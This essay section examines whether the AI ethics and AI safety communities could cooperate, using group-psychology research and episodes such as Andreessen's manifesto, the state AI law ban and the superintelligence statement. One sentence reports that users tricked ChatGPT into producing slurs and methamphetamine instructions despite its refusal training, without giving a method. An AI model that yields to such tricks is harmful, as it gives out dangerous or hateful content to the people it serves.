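Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed the common in-group identity model to explain why joint tasks help. They argued that bias falls when people who used to think of "us" and "them" start to think of a larger "us". In one of their experiments, students formed groups of three, which then met in pairs. Some pairs sat in mixed order around a table and chose a single new name, while others sat apart and kept their old names. Students in the merged groups showed less bias, mainly because they thought better of the people from the other original group.

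"Responsible AI" is an obvious name for a larger group that includes both communities, but Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel have argued that people tend to picture a larger group as resembling their own part of it. A safety researcher may picture a typical responsible AI expert as someone who tests advanced models, while an ethics researcher may picture someone who audits welfare software. Each will then see the other as a poor example of a responsible AI expert.

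A common identity can also work against the weaker group. In a laboratory experiment, Tamar Saguy and her colleagues gave one group the power to divide course credits between itself and another group. When the two groups had first talked about what they had in common, the weaker group expected a fairer division, but the stronger group was no more generous. Ethics researchers who believe that the safety community has more money and better access to ministers might reasonably ask what they would gain from an alliance before joining one.

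### A third side in the debate

Häggström counts Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun among the accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that regulation and excessive caution will delay the benefits of AI. The effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that its founding account described a duty to follow the "will of the universe" towards ever more intelligent civilisations. Fewer people have used the label since 2024, but a group of investors and officials close to President Trump, which Justen calls the Tech Right, has taken up the movement's opposition to regulation.

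A third side in the AI debate doesn't automatically unite the ethics and safety communities. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 LessWrong post, points out that the alliances change depending on the question.

| Question | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Is too little regulation a greater danger than too much? | Ethics and safety: yes | Accelerationists: no |
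| Should extinction be a major worry now? | Safety: yes | Ethics and accelerationists: no |
| Could human-level AI arrive within a few years? | Safety and accelerationists: yes | Ethics: no |

Accelerationists are a common opponent only when the argument is about regulation. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI threatens human existence, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. LeCun saw the risks as technical problems that engineers would solve, while Mitchell thought job losses and disinformation mattered more.

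The table simplifies the positions. The post groups the ethics side with people worried about China and calls them all "realists". One reader objected that Bengio fears both extinction and concentrated power, and that the heads of the leading AI companies fit none of the three camps. The post's writer suspected that cooperation between the groups "may not happen at all".

### Alexander's call for joint action

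On 12 December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the blogger Scott Alexander asked the two communities to work together. Users had already tricked the chatbot into writing racist slurs and explaining how to make methamphetamine, although OpenAI had trained it to refuse. In the passage that Häggström quotes, Alexander argued that people who want less racist AI and people who fear "murderbots" have the same problem, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

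His proposal resembles Sherif's water supply more than the softball match, since it depends on a shared problem and needs no enemy. But many ethics researchers worry less about whether a company can control its AI than about what the company will do with it. A chatbot that obeys its owner perfectly could still reject poor tenants if the owner wants it to. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argued that making AI controllable might amount to "building a superweapon" for the powerful people whom the realists fear. Someone replied that alignment researchers want AI to follow the public's values and wouldn't hand it to a small clique. That may be their intention, but the companies that own the models will make the decision.

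Häggström agrees with Alexander and sees the communities as natural allies against accelerationism. Émile Torres argues instead that safety advocates and accelerationists belong to the same ideological family, which is the idea behind the term TESCREAL. Torres also said on a podcast in 2024 that superintelligence is an inherently Western and colonial project, a view that leaves little reason to help safety researchers make it safe.

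Some of the history supports Torres. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, all took part in the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. Justen quotes Yudkowsky declaring in about 1998 that "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" was the meaning of life for the time being. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. But Yudkowsky now wants to stop the development of advanced AI.

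Recent financial ties are a better reason for distrust. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and his wife Cari Tuna invested in Anthropic in 2021. Justen puts their stake at more than $500 million and says they reportedly moved it to a separate non-profit in early 2025. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, married one of Anthropic's founders and joined the company in January 2025. Justen, whose employer receives money from the same funder, also reports that safety advocates disagree about Anthropic. People close to Yudkowsky tend to call the company hypocritical, while people close to Open Philanthropy hope that a cautious developer will raise standards. An ethics group that wants an ally against the AI companies would find Yudkowsky's circle easier to work with.

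### AlgorithmWatch's objection

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, keeps its distance from longtermist safety work. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that research on present harms and research on future harms could complement each other. But they write that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermist methods dominate.

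They object to how longtermists value outcomes, which is by multiplying the chance of each outcome by the number of people it affects. Someone who expects a trillion future people will value a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction as highly as saving a million lives. By this method, hardly any present injustice matters as much, and no right is safe from being outweighed by benefits to other people. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities come from experts' opinions about unprecedented events. They also suspect that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a serious threat.

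This is a strong argument against letting longtermists set everyone's priorities. It is a weaker argument against working with the AI safety community, because people can fear AI without being longtermists, and can support the same law without sharing a theory of ethics.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In October 2023 Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* attacked both communities in one sentence. It described a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and listed the names under which the campaign supposedly operates. According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, these include "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, the idea that people should be careful with innovations that could do harm. Andreessen said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but he also argued that slowing AI down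 causes deaths that AI could have prevented and is therefore a form of murder.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen's case about lives saved would have been powerful without his list of enemies. The manifesto should have helped unite the two communities if being attacked together were enough, but they don't seem to have replied jointly, and at least one ethicist used the occasion to reject both the safety community and Andreessen's camp.

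The following month, Helfrich, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, quoted the manifesto with alarm in *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*. She acknowledged that her interest in reducing risk might seem to put her on the side of the "doomers". But she argued that doomers and "boomers" both mistakenly believe human-level AI is close, and that safety efforts should concentrate on present harms, such as the psychological damage to gig workers who clean up the output of AI models. People who shared her view had organised an "AI Fringe" around the Bletchley Park summit.

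Andreessen's list also named sustainability and corporate social responsibility, so ethics researchers looking for allies could turn to environmentalists and trade unions before safety researchers. Being insulted by the same person also doesn't give the two communities a task they have to do together, as the stalled truck did for the groups in Sherif's experiment.

### The campaign over state AI laws

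In 2025 the accelerationists created a practical problem for both communities. Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to ban American states from enforcing their own AI laws for a ten-year period. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, supported the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Justen calls the opposition a "horseshoe coalition" because it joined the two ends of American politics, with Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Senator Josh Hawley on the same side as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. In November the ban's supporters tried to add it to a defence bill. More than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it, and the attempt failed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

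People from both communities opposed the ban. Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, criticised it before a House committee in May 2025, and the Future of Life Institute also spoke out against it. No leading figure in either community appears to have defended it. Each community had laws to protect, as Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and California passed one on catastrophic risks from advanced models in September 2025.

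This issue was unusually easy to agree on. A ban on all state laws threatened both communities' projects, so they could oppose it without deciding whether preventing discrimination or catastrophe mattered more. They would have to decide that to draft a federal law together. Their shared opposition also does not show that they coordinated. Justen credits politicians with the victory and mentions no joint work between ethics and safety organisations. Each could have lobbied its own contacts without speaking to the other.

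### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". A preamble lists people's concerns, from economic disempowerment and lost civil liberties to extinction. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures within weeks and later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

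Many members of the AI safety community signed the call for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with Bannon, Prince Harry, Susan Rice and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. The organisers wanted to reach Trump's supporters, according to *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* (CBS News). Tegmark told CBS News that earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds".

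Hardin names none of the best-known ethics researchers. The closest are Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI ethics, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who studies how automation affects workers. An organiser picks names that will impress the public, so others from the ethics community may be among the thousands of less famous signatories. Someone who didn't sign may also not have been asked.

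The statement's wording addresses some of the ethics community's complaints. A month earlier, Loi and colleagues had objected that people treat superintelligence as inevitable and ignore democratic choice, but the statement presents it as something the public can refuse. Loi and colleagues had also argued that longtermists concentrate on risks that don't threaten the companies' business. This prohibition would forbid what several companies say they are trying to build. An ethics researcher could still decline to sign because a call to ban superintelligence implies that it is possible.

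The clearest recorded objections came from outside both communities. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, according to *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*. He argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". This is a fair point, since the statement doesn't say who would enforce the ban or how. Russell responded to the general worry about a ban by describing the ban as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

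### Signing together and working together

Bannon and Rice signed the same statement, but that doesn't show that they trust each other. Signing takes a minute, and the people who sign don't have to meet. In Sherif's experiment, the boys spent days on tasks that failed unless both groups helped. The statement and the campaign over state laws were weak tests of his theory because people could take part in either without relying on anyone from the other community.

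The two communities show little sign yet of closer cooperation, which would mean sharing money, data or credit, and accepting each other's criticism without assuming bad faith.

The Future of Life Institute has kept building coalitions in 2026. In February it launched a campaign for AI regulation called Protect What's Human. In March it announced shared principles with conservative, progressive and civil society groups, and then a partnership with Florida's state agencies, at the direction of Governor Ron DeSantis, to protect families from harmful AI companions. Ethics researchers could join campaigns on child safety and corporate power. But many of them are on the political left, and an alliance with DeSantis or Bannon may put them off even when they support the policy.

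### How people describe the factions now

Descriptions of the debate have changed since 2023. That year, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier divided the participants into "doomsayers", who feared extinction; "reformers", who were the ethics community; and "warriors", who wanted AI for national security or profit. Schneier sided mainly with the reformers but thought the doomsayers should also demand that AI not "profile and exploit us in the present".

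According to Justen's guide, which covers events up to December 2025, the main contest in the White House is between the Tech Right and Trump's populist supporters, who distrust large technology companies. Neither AI safety nor AI ethics has power there, and both are frequent targets. By Sherif's reasoning, their shared weakness should make cooperation more attractive.

Justen, however, sees the two communities moving apart in another way. He thinks the ethics community has merged into a wider left-wing opposition to AI, which he calls "Bluesky AI" and which also objects to the technology's use of water, energy and copyrighted work, whereas safety advocates generally like technology and enjoy riding in driverless taxis. His label is unfair to researchers who never use Bluesky, but he identifies a new difficulty. People who want safer chatbots can oppose the same careless company as people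 who want fewer chatbots, and still disagree with them about what it should do.

Safety's critics in government and in AI ethics have used the same vocabulary. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about AI. The University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (May 2026) summarises Emily Bender's criticism of AI companies. Sacks was defending rapid development, while Bender was accusing the companies of using warnings to distract people from environmental damage and exploited workers. She didn't mention safety researchers, but one who reads both pieces could easily conclude that the ethicists have joined the accelerationists.
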